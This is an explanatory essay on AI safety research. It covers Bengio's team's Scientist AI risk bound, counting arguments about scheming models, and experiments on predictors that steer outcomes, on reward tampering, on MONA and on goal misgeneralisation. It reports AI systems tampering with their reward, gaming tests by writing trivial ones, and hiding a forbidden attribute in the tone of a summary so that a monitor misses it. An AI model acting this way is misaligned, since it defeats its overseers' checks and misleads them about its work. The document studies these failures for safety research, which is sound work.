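Designers name a harmful event, H. Each predictor has a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of H by more than a set amount. To judge a predictor as a whole, the theory uses the posterior to calculate the odds of H when the guarded system runs and the odds of H when it never answers. The predictor is dangerous if the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second exceeds a threshold, A_safe.

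Next, sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Two numbers enter the bound:

- R_shell is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks, taken in whichever band has the highest share.
- C_bad is the factor by which training can raise that share. Requirement 5.23 says that, at every training step and in every band, the dangerous share among trained networks is at most C_bad times the share among randomly initialised networks in the same band.

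Theorem 5.26 then states that at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof splits the chance that the network is dangerous by band. This chance is the sum, over all bands, of the chance that the network is in the band times the dangerous share of that band. Requirement 5.23 caps each share at C_bad times the initial share, which is at most R_shell, so each share is at most C_bad × R_shell. The chances of being in each band sum to 1, so the total is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

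For example, suppose that in every band, at most one random network in a million is dangerous, and that training raises this share at most fiftyfold in any band. Then the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in 20,000, whichever bands the run passes through.

The team say that the proof is algebra once Requirement 5.23 is granted. The requirement is only that some finite constant C_bad exists. If half of all trained networks in a band were dangerous, the requirement could still hold with a very large C_bad, and the theorem would then give a bound of at least one half. The theorem is reassuring only if one believes that the product is small, and the team say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

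The argument for a small C_bad is that training gives no signal favouring dangerous predictors, so it could concentrate on them only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something it does reward, such as coherence. The requirement compares networks with equal loss, so any tendency for better predictors to be more dangerous shows up in R_shell instead of C_bad.

In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio put the guarantee more strongly, saying that it protects against anything a randomly initialised network could not do, short of incredible bad luck. But a random network cannot forecast the weather either, and training produces networks that can. A behaviour that a random network lacks is therefore unlikely after training only if training does not lead to it, and C_bad has to cover that condition. Bengio also said that adding noise to training helps to secure the guarantee,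 while the paper says that noise may help and that its effect on C_bad still needs theoretical and experimental study.

A fallback result does not need Requirement 5.23. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system's risk approaches the risk it would have if it ran on the posterior. This requires that the predictor become accurate and that the guarded system be safe enough when it runs on the posterior. The result does not establish how much training is enough, and real training is always finite.

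### Ten thousand errors

To show why dangerous predictors should be rare, the team describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to many users who were healthy at the start. They suppose that this takes 100 users, with 100 turns in each conversation at which the guardrail wrongly accepts a harmful reply. That makes 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is

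0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10 to the power −20,000.

The theorem's bound holds even if the errors are strongly correlated, because R_shell is the actual share of networks that produce the whole pattern. But the illustration needs independent errors, because correlation could make that share much larger. If one network in a million had a single flaw that caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be at least one in a million.

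Single flaws of this kind are easy to describe. Suppose the bank with the panic threshold has a 0.30 chance of a run if no forecast is published, but the network wrongly estimates that the bank will fail with probability 0.95 whatever anyone publishes. When the program evaluates a forecast of 0.95, the network's estimate of 0.95 is correct. The guardrail compares this with the network's estimate for publishing no forecast, which is also 0.95, so it detects no added risk. The newspaper publishes 0.95 and the depositors panic.

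The network is wrong about what would have happened if the newspaper had published no forecast or a lower one. The newspaper never does either, so this bank's later history never exposes the errors. A false generalization about a type of bank causes the same error at every bank of that type.

A predictor that has learned nothing can have the same effect as one with a false belief. A freshly initialised network gives nearly the same answer to every question, so it predicts almost the same risk whether a reply is released or withheld, and the guardrail accepts all 10,000 replies. If the chatbot does harm when unchecked, this network counts as dangerous, and random networks like it are common. R_shell takes its value from the worst band, so a high-loss band full of such networks could make the bound useless even if no low-loss band contained any dangerous ones.

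The appendix discusses a guardrail that blocks anything whose estimated chance of harm is above a fixed level. An ignorant network that answers about 0.5 to everything would make this guardrail block every reply. The appendix also gives a finer bound that weights each band by the chance that training is in it at that step, so bands of ignorant networks stop mattering once training has left them.

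### How many independent ways there are to be wrong

The appendix also replaces the multiplication with geometry. In its simplest version, the errors of the predictors in a band spread evenly over d independent directions, and m of those directions matter for the harm. On average, the harm-related directions hold a share m/d of the total squared error. A predictor is dangerous if they hold a share v that is well above the average. The fraction of dangerous predictors is then at most

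exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/u) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − u))]), with u = m/d.

Here are three cases in which the average share is 1% and a predictor becomes dangerous at 2%:

| Independent directions | Harm-related directions | Upper bound on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 10 to the power −850 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 3 in a billion |
| 200 | 2 | 0.68 |

The percentages are the same in each row, so the result depends on the number of independent directions. The team take this to be roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, which is astronomically large. But a network answers them all with one set of weights, and it generalises because learning one thing changes many answers together. The team acknowledge that the bound weakens, and can collapse, if harm-related errors lie along directions that fill much of the band. A single false belief that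 changes thousands of answers may well be such a direction.

Bengio's team argue that the source of the errors does not matter, whether it is an inner optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe, an ordinary mistake or a false theory about a hidden agent. In every case, they say, the harm requires a structured pattern of wrong answers, and such patterns are rare at any given loss. They are right that few patterns of answers have this structure, but that does not establish how few networks produce one, since a simple rule can generate a very elaborate pattern.

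Their other reply is that a network with a hidden aim would have to reveal it in explanations that people can audit, or else keep up a coherent set of errors that training penalises. The audit could fail in the bank example, because an auditor would find only a claim that the bank is weak. The argument about errors is stronger, because the design requires training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, including the chance of a run after silence, which the false belief gets wrong. How strongly training corrects that belief depends on the weights. If questions about harm made up 1% of the total, and one in ten thousand of them concerned this type of bank, a squared error of 0.65² on those questions would add less than one millionth to the average loss.

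### What random networks reveal about trained ones

R_shell describes randomly initialised networks that have a given loss. Networks with losses as low as those training reaches are so rare that nobody will ever draw one at random. A network that guessed would answer all of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly about once in 10^30 tries, and a useful predictor must get far more than that right. The share of dangerous networks in a low-loss band is well defined, but we cannot measure it by drawing random networks.

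The share of predictors that steer may change as the loss falls, so the share at high loss is a poor guide to the share at low loss. In the discussion of an online post, *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter objects that the post imagines an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to predict, whereas people actually build predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extending it to new ones. The reply is that the best-fitting model is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses based on results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

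If the reply is right, the dangerous share rises as the loss falls. But the posterior is the only predictor with zero loss, so if it is safe, as the theory assumes, the share must eventually drop again. The argument doesn't establish the loss at which the share peaks or how high the peak is.

The team propose testing the premise by training many networks from independent random starts, sorting them into narrow bands and searching for dangerous ones, especially in the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would count against a small R_shell. They add that such tests can refute the premise but not certify it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one network in a million is dangerous, researchers would have to train about three million networks and find no dangerous ones.

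A positive result would also be hard to attribute. Trained networks already reflect whatever concentration training has caused, so finding many dangerous ones would show that the product of the two factors is large, but not which factor makes it large. A search that optimises networks to be dangerous would surely find some, but this would show that they exist and little about how common they are.

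For C_bad, the team suggest a separate test of whether quantities that drive training, such as the size of the gradient or the curvature of the loss, predict which networks within a band belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. If they do, training can favor dangerous networks by accident.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence about C_bad. For small networks, it compared the probability that gradient descent settles on a particular function with the probability of drawing that function by choosing weights at random, given that the function fits the training data. It estimated the second probability with an approximation and found that the two were closely correlated. This suggests that, at equal loss, training resembles random drawing more than one might expect. However, the two probabilities could still differ by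 a factor of a thousand for a rare set of functions, and the study did not examine forecasters that influence events.

The bound also depends on training starting from random weights. The Scientist AI predictor, as the paper specifies it, does not start from an existing language model, but early demonstrations may have to. In the interview, Bengio proposes showing the approach at small scale by fine-tuning or by using smaller models, and according to the paper, fine-tuning experiments could provide evidence. But a fine-tuned network starts with whatever it absorbed from human writing, and the share of dangerous networks at that starting point could be very different from the share among random ones.

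### What the counting arguments count

Bengio (2025) gave an earlier version of the rarity argument in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In the board game Go, if one move in a hundred is good and a player must find a good one about 100 times, random play wins with probability 0.01 to the power 100, or 10 to the power −200. Bengio measures a system's agency by the logarithm of such numbers, here about 664 bits. Highly agentic predictors are a tiny fraction of all predictors, so training should be unlikely to find one by chance. He adds the conditions that the system has no two-way interaction with the world during training and is not optimised for prediction errors it anticipates making in future.

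Go also provides a counterexample to the simplest form of this argument. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a network trained only to predict the moves of expert players. During training, it was not rewarded for winning and did not play against opponents. Yet when it played its predicted moves without looking ahead, it beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in 97% of games. The experts were trying to win, so learning to predict their moves well meant learning a good strategy.

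The Scientist AI design addresses this by converting human writing into records of who said what, and by requiring that people ask the predictor only factual questions. A prediction that an expert would play a certain move does no harm until something plays that move. So the claim that coordinated behavior won't arise by chance depends on the conversion working well, as well as on the absence of a reward for outcomes.

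Another counting argument reaches the opposite conclusion. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers schemers, models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Many long-term goals would give a model that motive, while a model that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal, so there seem to be more ways to be a schemer. Carlsmith treats this argument as suggestive and estimates a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, if the model is goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme.

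Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that counting possibilities and treating them as equally likely would also show that neural networks cannot generalise. Twenty new yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. All but one contain a mistake, and all fit the training data equally well because the questions were not in it. Yet trained networks often get most new questions right, so this kind of counting is a bad way to predict what training finds.

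This objection applies to rare disasters as much as to common ones. Correct answers to new questions are a tiny fraction of possible answers, and training never directly rewards them, but it finds them anyway because simple general rules produce them. The figure of 10 to the power −20,000 for the chatbot relies on the same kind of counting. The theorem does not, because it weights networks by how often random initialisation produces them, which already favors simple rules. How reassuring the theorem is therefore depends on whether a simple rule can produce harmful answers at low loss.

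Carlsmith's argument transfers badly to predictors for a different reason. It assumes that a model has goals and concerns which ones it has, but whether a forecaster has any goals is an open question.

### A safe person as the target

Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the Scientist AI paper, defends another kind of predictor with Marcus Hutter in *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). An imitation learner predicts what a human demonstrator would do and then does it. People very rarely try to cause human extinction, and would be unlikely to succeed, so an accurate imitator should not cause it either. Cohen and Hutter also reject six arguments to the contrary. In most of these, some part of the learner takes over the learner's behavior for its own ends, which they find implausible in each case.

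Both arguments start with a target that seems safe and conclude that training would not go wrong in a way that makes a system dangerous. The researchers disagree about the target. Bengio's team regard imitation of human drives as a source of danger, while Cohen and Hutter rely on the demonstrators' ordinary decency and limits.

A good imitator of an economist, forecasting a bank run for a newspaper, might shade its forecast to calm depositors, because economists sometimes do. That is steering, though far less harmful than extinction, and Cohen and Hutter's conclusion does not address it. The posterior would instead give the probability of a run that the evidence supports. However, an imitator's accuracy is easier to check, because people can compare its behavior with the demonstrator's, whereas nobody can compute the posterior for a large set of natural-language questions.

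### Harms that the bound does not cover

The theorem measures danger by the posterior, which can be wrong. If the records contain no bank whose depositors panic at a forecast, the posterior may assign negligible probability to harm from publishing one, and a network that matches the posterior counts as safe. The team exclude harms from such honest mistakes, as well as misuse, adversarial questions, records or priors deliberately arranged to produce a harmful forecast, interactions between several predictors, and agents that developers build on top of a predictor.

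They also assume that a system running on the posterior would stay within the risk threshold over its whole period of use. The guardrail checks one answer at a time. If each of ten answers doubled the odds of a harm, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise 1,024-fold even though every answer had passed a check that allows a doubling. The team suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details for later.

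One published response, *AI Safety* (September 2026), accepts the design as one layer of a larger system. It uses the predictor to anticipate risk, for example when an automated agent proposes to install a software patch, and adds independent verification and operational controls. Those additions would address some of the exclusions, since checks outside the predictor do not depend on its estimates being honest.

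The safety argument covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. Its most important exclusion for performative prediction is smaller harms, such as a single bank run, which may need neither. For the bank with two fixed points, the false belief that it was doomed consisted of a few wrong answers about one institution, and the newspaper's published forecast came true. If the designers had defined the harmful event as a collapse of the whole banking system, that network might count as safe under the theorem.

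## Experiments in which the incentive was cut

Nobody can compute the two factors in the loss-band bound, but researchers can run a simpler check. They can train a system in a setting that rewards control, remove that reward, and see whether the system stops exercising control. A few groups have done this since 2020 with small networks, game-playing agents and language models. Most of these systems choose actions instead of publishing forecasts, so the results apply to predictors mainly by analogy.

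### Learners that behave until an outer loop selects among them

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change the source of their own inputs. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by driving away the users it finds hard to predict. An incentive to do this exists whenever doing it would improve the score. They call the incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and training.

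The first test is a simple prediction problem. At each step, a learner with no inputs predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. However, if its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be zero at the next step. Under squared error, a prediction just above 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the present loss and removes the variance of the first number from the next loss. If that variance is more than 0.25, a learner that counted both steps would gain by making that prediction.

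In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by half a point and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. Training counted only the immediate reward, so the intended behavior was to defect, although an agent that always cooperated would earn more over time.

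Learners with ordinary gradient-based training passed both tests. They predicted zero and defected, and almost never acted on the longer-term incentive.

This changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which tunes networks by training many copies side by side. At fixed intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the reward stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals, learners often predicted above 0.5 in the first test and cooperated in the second.

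Each gradient update still counted only the present step. But the selection step, called the outer loop, compared learners on scores that their own earlier behavior had influenced. A learner that had recently predicted above 0.5 had an easier first number to predict, so its score improved and selection was more likely to copy it.

Steering also appeared when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago, and that earlier cooperation raises its present reward.

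They tested the two explanations separately. First, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last few steps. This loop produced cooperation only when the total covered more than one step. Then they removed the outer loop and used a Q-learner, which keeps an average reward for each move and usually plays the move with the higher average. If cooperation and defection had preceded each move equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But a Q-learner usually repeats its last move, so each move's average comes mostly from steps that followed the same move.

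In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner settled into cooperating most of the time, and the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only when it started with one stored memory of defecting and a first step that followed cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The newspaper that publishes whichever forecast has the best logged average is the same kind of learner.

### Rotating learners through different environments

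The proposed remedy was context swapping. For example, ten learners might train in ten copies of the environment, each moving to the next copy after every step. A learner that sacrifices present reward to improve its environment then benefits whichever learner arrives next. This makes selection less likely to favor it, as long as there are more learners than steps between selections.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop. With swapping, no Q-learners cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

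Context swapping did not appreciably reduce the drift in users' interests in a more complicated simulation, a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article each user would click on, and this prediction determined the top story. The simulated users became more interested in the top story's topic, and those who liked the story came back more often. Population-based training raised accuracy sooner than ordinary training and changed users' interests faster and more. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60%. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

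These experiments did not test the learners outside their training conditions. The prediction test has no inputs, so it could not include unfamiliar ones, and in the news simulation the researchers measured drift in the same environments where the networks were learning.

### What the diagram has to include

In these experiments, a diagram of one gradient update has no path from a prediction's effects to the score for that update. The path runs through the outer loop. A prediction changes the environment, which changes the learner's later score, and the outer loop keeps or discards the learner based on that score. A diagram of the trained network's incentives must therefore include every step that uses data the network has influenced, such as tuning settings, choosing which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to release, and retraining on records made after release.

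For example, suppose a publisher runs ten copies of a network in ten towns to forecast the chance of a bank run. Each town has a bank whose depositors panic at any forecast of 0.5 or more. Nine copies settle at 0.30 and one at 0.95. All ten are accurate, so training with the stop-gradient doesn't change them. But the expected Brier loss is 0.21 for each of the nine and 0.0475 for the tenth. If the publisher keeps the copy with the lowest loss and installs it everywhere, the chance of a run in the other nine towns rises from 30% to 95%.

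For the original bank, which has a single fixed point at 0.5, gradient updates would counteract selection. A copy that drifted to 0.6 would lower its expected loss only from 0.25 to 0.248, and the next update would move it back toward 0.5. Selection is most harmful when the steered forecast is also correct.

The publisher can avoid the problem by comparing copies on outcomes that the forecasts could not have affected. On records from before anyone published a forecast, when the chance of a run was 0.30, the copy that predicts 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.63, while the others still have 0.21. Selection then favors the accurate copies. The Scientist AI design has a similar rule.

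Retraining needs the same attention because, according to the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), it is the usual response to performativity in supervised learning. Retraining restores the incentive only if something credits one round's forecasts with a later round's results. The Q-learner's running averages did this, even though its designers had set it to optimize only immediate reward.

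### Path-specific objectives in two simulations

Two years later, Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives, which score an action only by its effects along chosen causal paths. Their first example is small enough to solve exactly. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river.

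An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a reward of 10. To measure what the designers wanted, the paper computes a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives this agent −1. The path-specific agent maximizes a score computed as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does. Under that score the short path is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one and gets 1 for both the reward and the corrected score.

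In one variant, the agent acts at random one time in ten, so it sometimes barges without any incentive to do so. It then takes the short path, because the person really is in the river, and its average corrected score is 0.9. The paper describes this as sensible in many cases, since the agent is responding to the world as it is. It also shows that removing the incentive to cause a harm does not remove the incentive to benefit from the harm once it has happened. The variant covers a situation that the intended behavior never reaches, but the agent's rule there comes from an exact solution, so it gives no evidence about how a network would generalise.

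The second experiment reused the news simulation from 2020, with 100 random seeds and 2,000 steps per run. It treated users' interests as the state to protect and their loyalty as something the recommender could legitimately influence. In the selection step, population-based training now ranked recommenders by how well they would have done if users' interests had followed a default course. The experiment tested the frozen, rule-based and simulated estimates of that course, with random recommendations as the simulated policy.

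All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the random-recommendation default slowing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping at first appeared to do better because it slowed learning. By the end it had produced more drift, because it had also made the recommenders more accurate.

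Drift continued under every method, even with random recommendations. In this simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. The experiment supports only the claim that removing the incentive removes the extra drift that comes from pursuing it, while the drift that comes from accurate recommendations remains. Again, all the measurements came from the environments where the recommenders were training.

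### Decoupled approval

In the news simulation, a recommender could improve its score by changing its users. A system may also be able to change the signal that reports its score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, using a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks in the game world, so the agent can change its own reward by moving them.

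The method has two parts. In the first, a supervisor rates how good each action is, including its later consequences, and the agent maximises only the present rating. It therefore has no reason to set up future chances to tamper. But if it comes across the blocks, moving them can still raise the rating of that same action.

The second part closes that route. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. Write k for the rated action, δ(k) for its true rating and c for the corruption caused by the action carried out. The training update multiplies the observed rating by the gradient of log π(k), where π(k) is the probability of choosing k. On average, this gives

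E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

The right-hand term splits into a product of two averages because the two actions are independent. The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. The corruption therefore contributes nothing to the average update. The counterfactual oracle works on the same principle, since it learns only from answers that nobody has acted on.

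In the main task, an episode counts as tampering if the observed and true feedback ever differ by more than 10. The return measures how well the agent did the intended task.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval only, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval only, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
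| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than the agent with incorruptible rewards, whose 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidents. Short-sighted training alone prevented much of the tampering. Approval-only agents did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when their route to the apples passed nearby.

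Using the detector gave worse results than using no detector. It caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent that was absent from its training. But an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A penalty leaves the path to the score in place, so the agent can still gain by finding gaps in detection, while cutting the path works without detection.

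One comparison concerns the limits of causal diagrams. The Q-learning version needs a correction for how often each action is rated. Without that correction, it received the same ratings but tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%. Uesato and colleagues conclude that knowing an algorithm's feedback isn't enough to determine what it optimises, so they analyse the updates themselves. This approach also suits the stop-gradient.

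The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, so it would fail if an action raised only its own rating. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is too strong for many real settings and that the game does not satisfy it. The experiment also used ratings from a network that had learned from the true rewards, whereas a real system would need people to provide them. Each result averages two training runs, and the evaluation used the same game as training. The paper leaves open whether agents might still learn to tamper when well-designed checks prevent it during training.

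### Withholding credit for later consequences in language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, applies the short-sighted half of this approach to language models. In its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, each action receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. Training gives the action no credit for what actually happens afterwards. By the same graphical test, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present judgment.

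Two of the MONA experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google language model. In one, the model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model rated the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. The model earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate tests it never saw. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. This held across ten random seeds.

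In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model with ordinary training exceeded that limit while almost never triggering a monitor for references to nationality. It had learned to describe the finances of English applicants, for whom the correct answer was always rejection, in more negative terms than those of Welsh ones. The MONA model scored about 0.4.

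The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, and the MONA model's did not change. This test goes a little beyond the training distribution, because no Welsh applicant in training had deserved rejection. The programming evaluation used 500 new problems of the same kind as the 649 in training.

In one run of the loan experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model with ordinary training still did not mention it, and still encoded it in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid the subject before their training began. The effects of earlier training can therefore outweigh the later training signal, which matters for any predictor that starts from an existing language model.

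The third experiment was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Agents learned this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA. The team also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the trick in all three runs. This rules out one explanation for the main result, that MONA agents avoid the trick only because they never come across it.

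The unlearning result may not carry over to forecasters. In the grid, the approval signal came from a policy that pushes in a single box, so a detour to block the camera earned a lower rating and training discouraged it. A stop-gradient does not discourage a forecast of 0.95 that comes true.

In another experiment, the team based approval on what a frozen copy of the model would decide after reading the summary, and the agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy. Approval now depended on an outcome, which restored the path that MONA had cut. In an auction game, ordinary training did not produce the expected collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. The paper also states that removing the incentive does not guarantee good behavior, even with perfect optimisation. An agent could take the first step of a longer scheme because that step is rewarded immediately.

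*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is the one follow-up from 2026, and it is small. Heath first reanalysed the original team's released results for the camera grid. Ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none, and MONA did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval signal with one learned from data. The best resulting agent never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Most of these experiments were run only once, and none lasted more than 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original. The follow-up used the same kind of grid, so it adds no evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

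### Forecasters that change the outcome

In the experiment closest to the bank run, from late 2024, Hudson trained models to predict outcomes for a decision maker who acts on the forecasts. The training software could differentiate through the decision, so the gradient included the steering term. With no countermeasure, the forecasts' influence on decisions compounded throughout training. These models also gained the most accuracy on the outcomes that their own forecasts had helped bring about.

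The main countermeasure scores a forecaster relative to a rival facing the same event. If the newspaper publishes p and its rival p′, the difference between their expected Brier losses is

p² − p′² − 2f(p − p′),

where f is the chance of a run. When the newspaper changes p, the steering part of the derivative is −2f′(p − p′), with f′ the slope of the depositors' reaction. It vanishes when the two forecasts are equal, because an easier event then helps both forecasters by the same amount. What remains is 2(p − f), the same update that the stop-gradient gives. Hudson's results agree with this. Exact zero-sum training behaved like training in a world where forecasts have no effect. A cheaper variant draws two slightly different forecasts from one model and treats each as a constant while updating the other.

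Hudson also measured accuracy with every possible action weighted equally, including actions that the forecasts steered the decision maker away from. This changes the mix of questions slightly but falls short of a test on unfamiliar ones.

Recent work on forecasts that change their own outcomes is mostly theoretical, and few experiments from 2025 and 2026 train a network on such forecasts. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove limits on a predictor's errors when its forecasts change the people in its data, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, the people in the data fulfil the forecasts and the wider population defies them. For example, a predictor could look accurate on an app's existing users and fail on new ones. The paper illustrates its bounds with real data on assignments to job training, but does not test whether a network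 learns to steer outcomes.

Other recent work studies the people who receive the forecasts. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants repeatedly made choices while an AI system predicted them. The system followed a fixed rule that it did not reveal to participants, and it did not learn during the task. Participants' behavior shifted depending on which rule the system used, which made its predictions more accurate. The system was not trained to steer people, so the experiment is not evidence about what networks learn. It does show why choosing between forecasters by their live accuracy is risky, since a developer who did so here would have rewarded the system that people had adapted to.

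## Experiments in which networks pursued aims their training did not reward

Most of the experiments that removed an incentive tested the network in the settings where it had trained. Other researchers have kept the reward the same, changed the setting after training, and observed how the network used the skills it had learned. None of their networks was a stop-gradient forecaster, but the results show how far behavior on unfamiliar inputs can depart from what the objective favored.

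### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The software generated new levels throughout training, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route, but in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

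The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a network keeps its capabilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from an ordinary breakdown, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

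The goal of reaching the end wall would also have fitted the training levels, so the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through that wall. It passed through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. By contrast, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave the highest value to positions beside the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

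Counting coins would have hidden much of this, because the agents would have seemed partly successful. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million time steps still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, even when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. The improvement was more gradual in a maze game, where a mouse had learned to go to the top right corner instead of to the cheese. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

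Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to any kind of learner and showed that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the training data are not completely ambiguous about the goal. In one of their games, apples earn a point and collisions with monsters lose one. Shields protect against monsters but earn nothing. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them, and they learned to collect shields. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, even though their training had rewarded apples and never shields. Training on 100-step games, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

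Another of their agents had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It kept receiving penalties, although it could observe each one as it arrived.

### Narrow training that changes a language model broadly

Language models can depart further from their training signal, because a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on new data) acts on a network that has already learned from a vast amount of text. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026)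 reports that Turner and colleagues later reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

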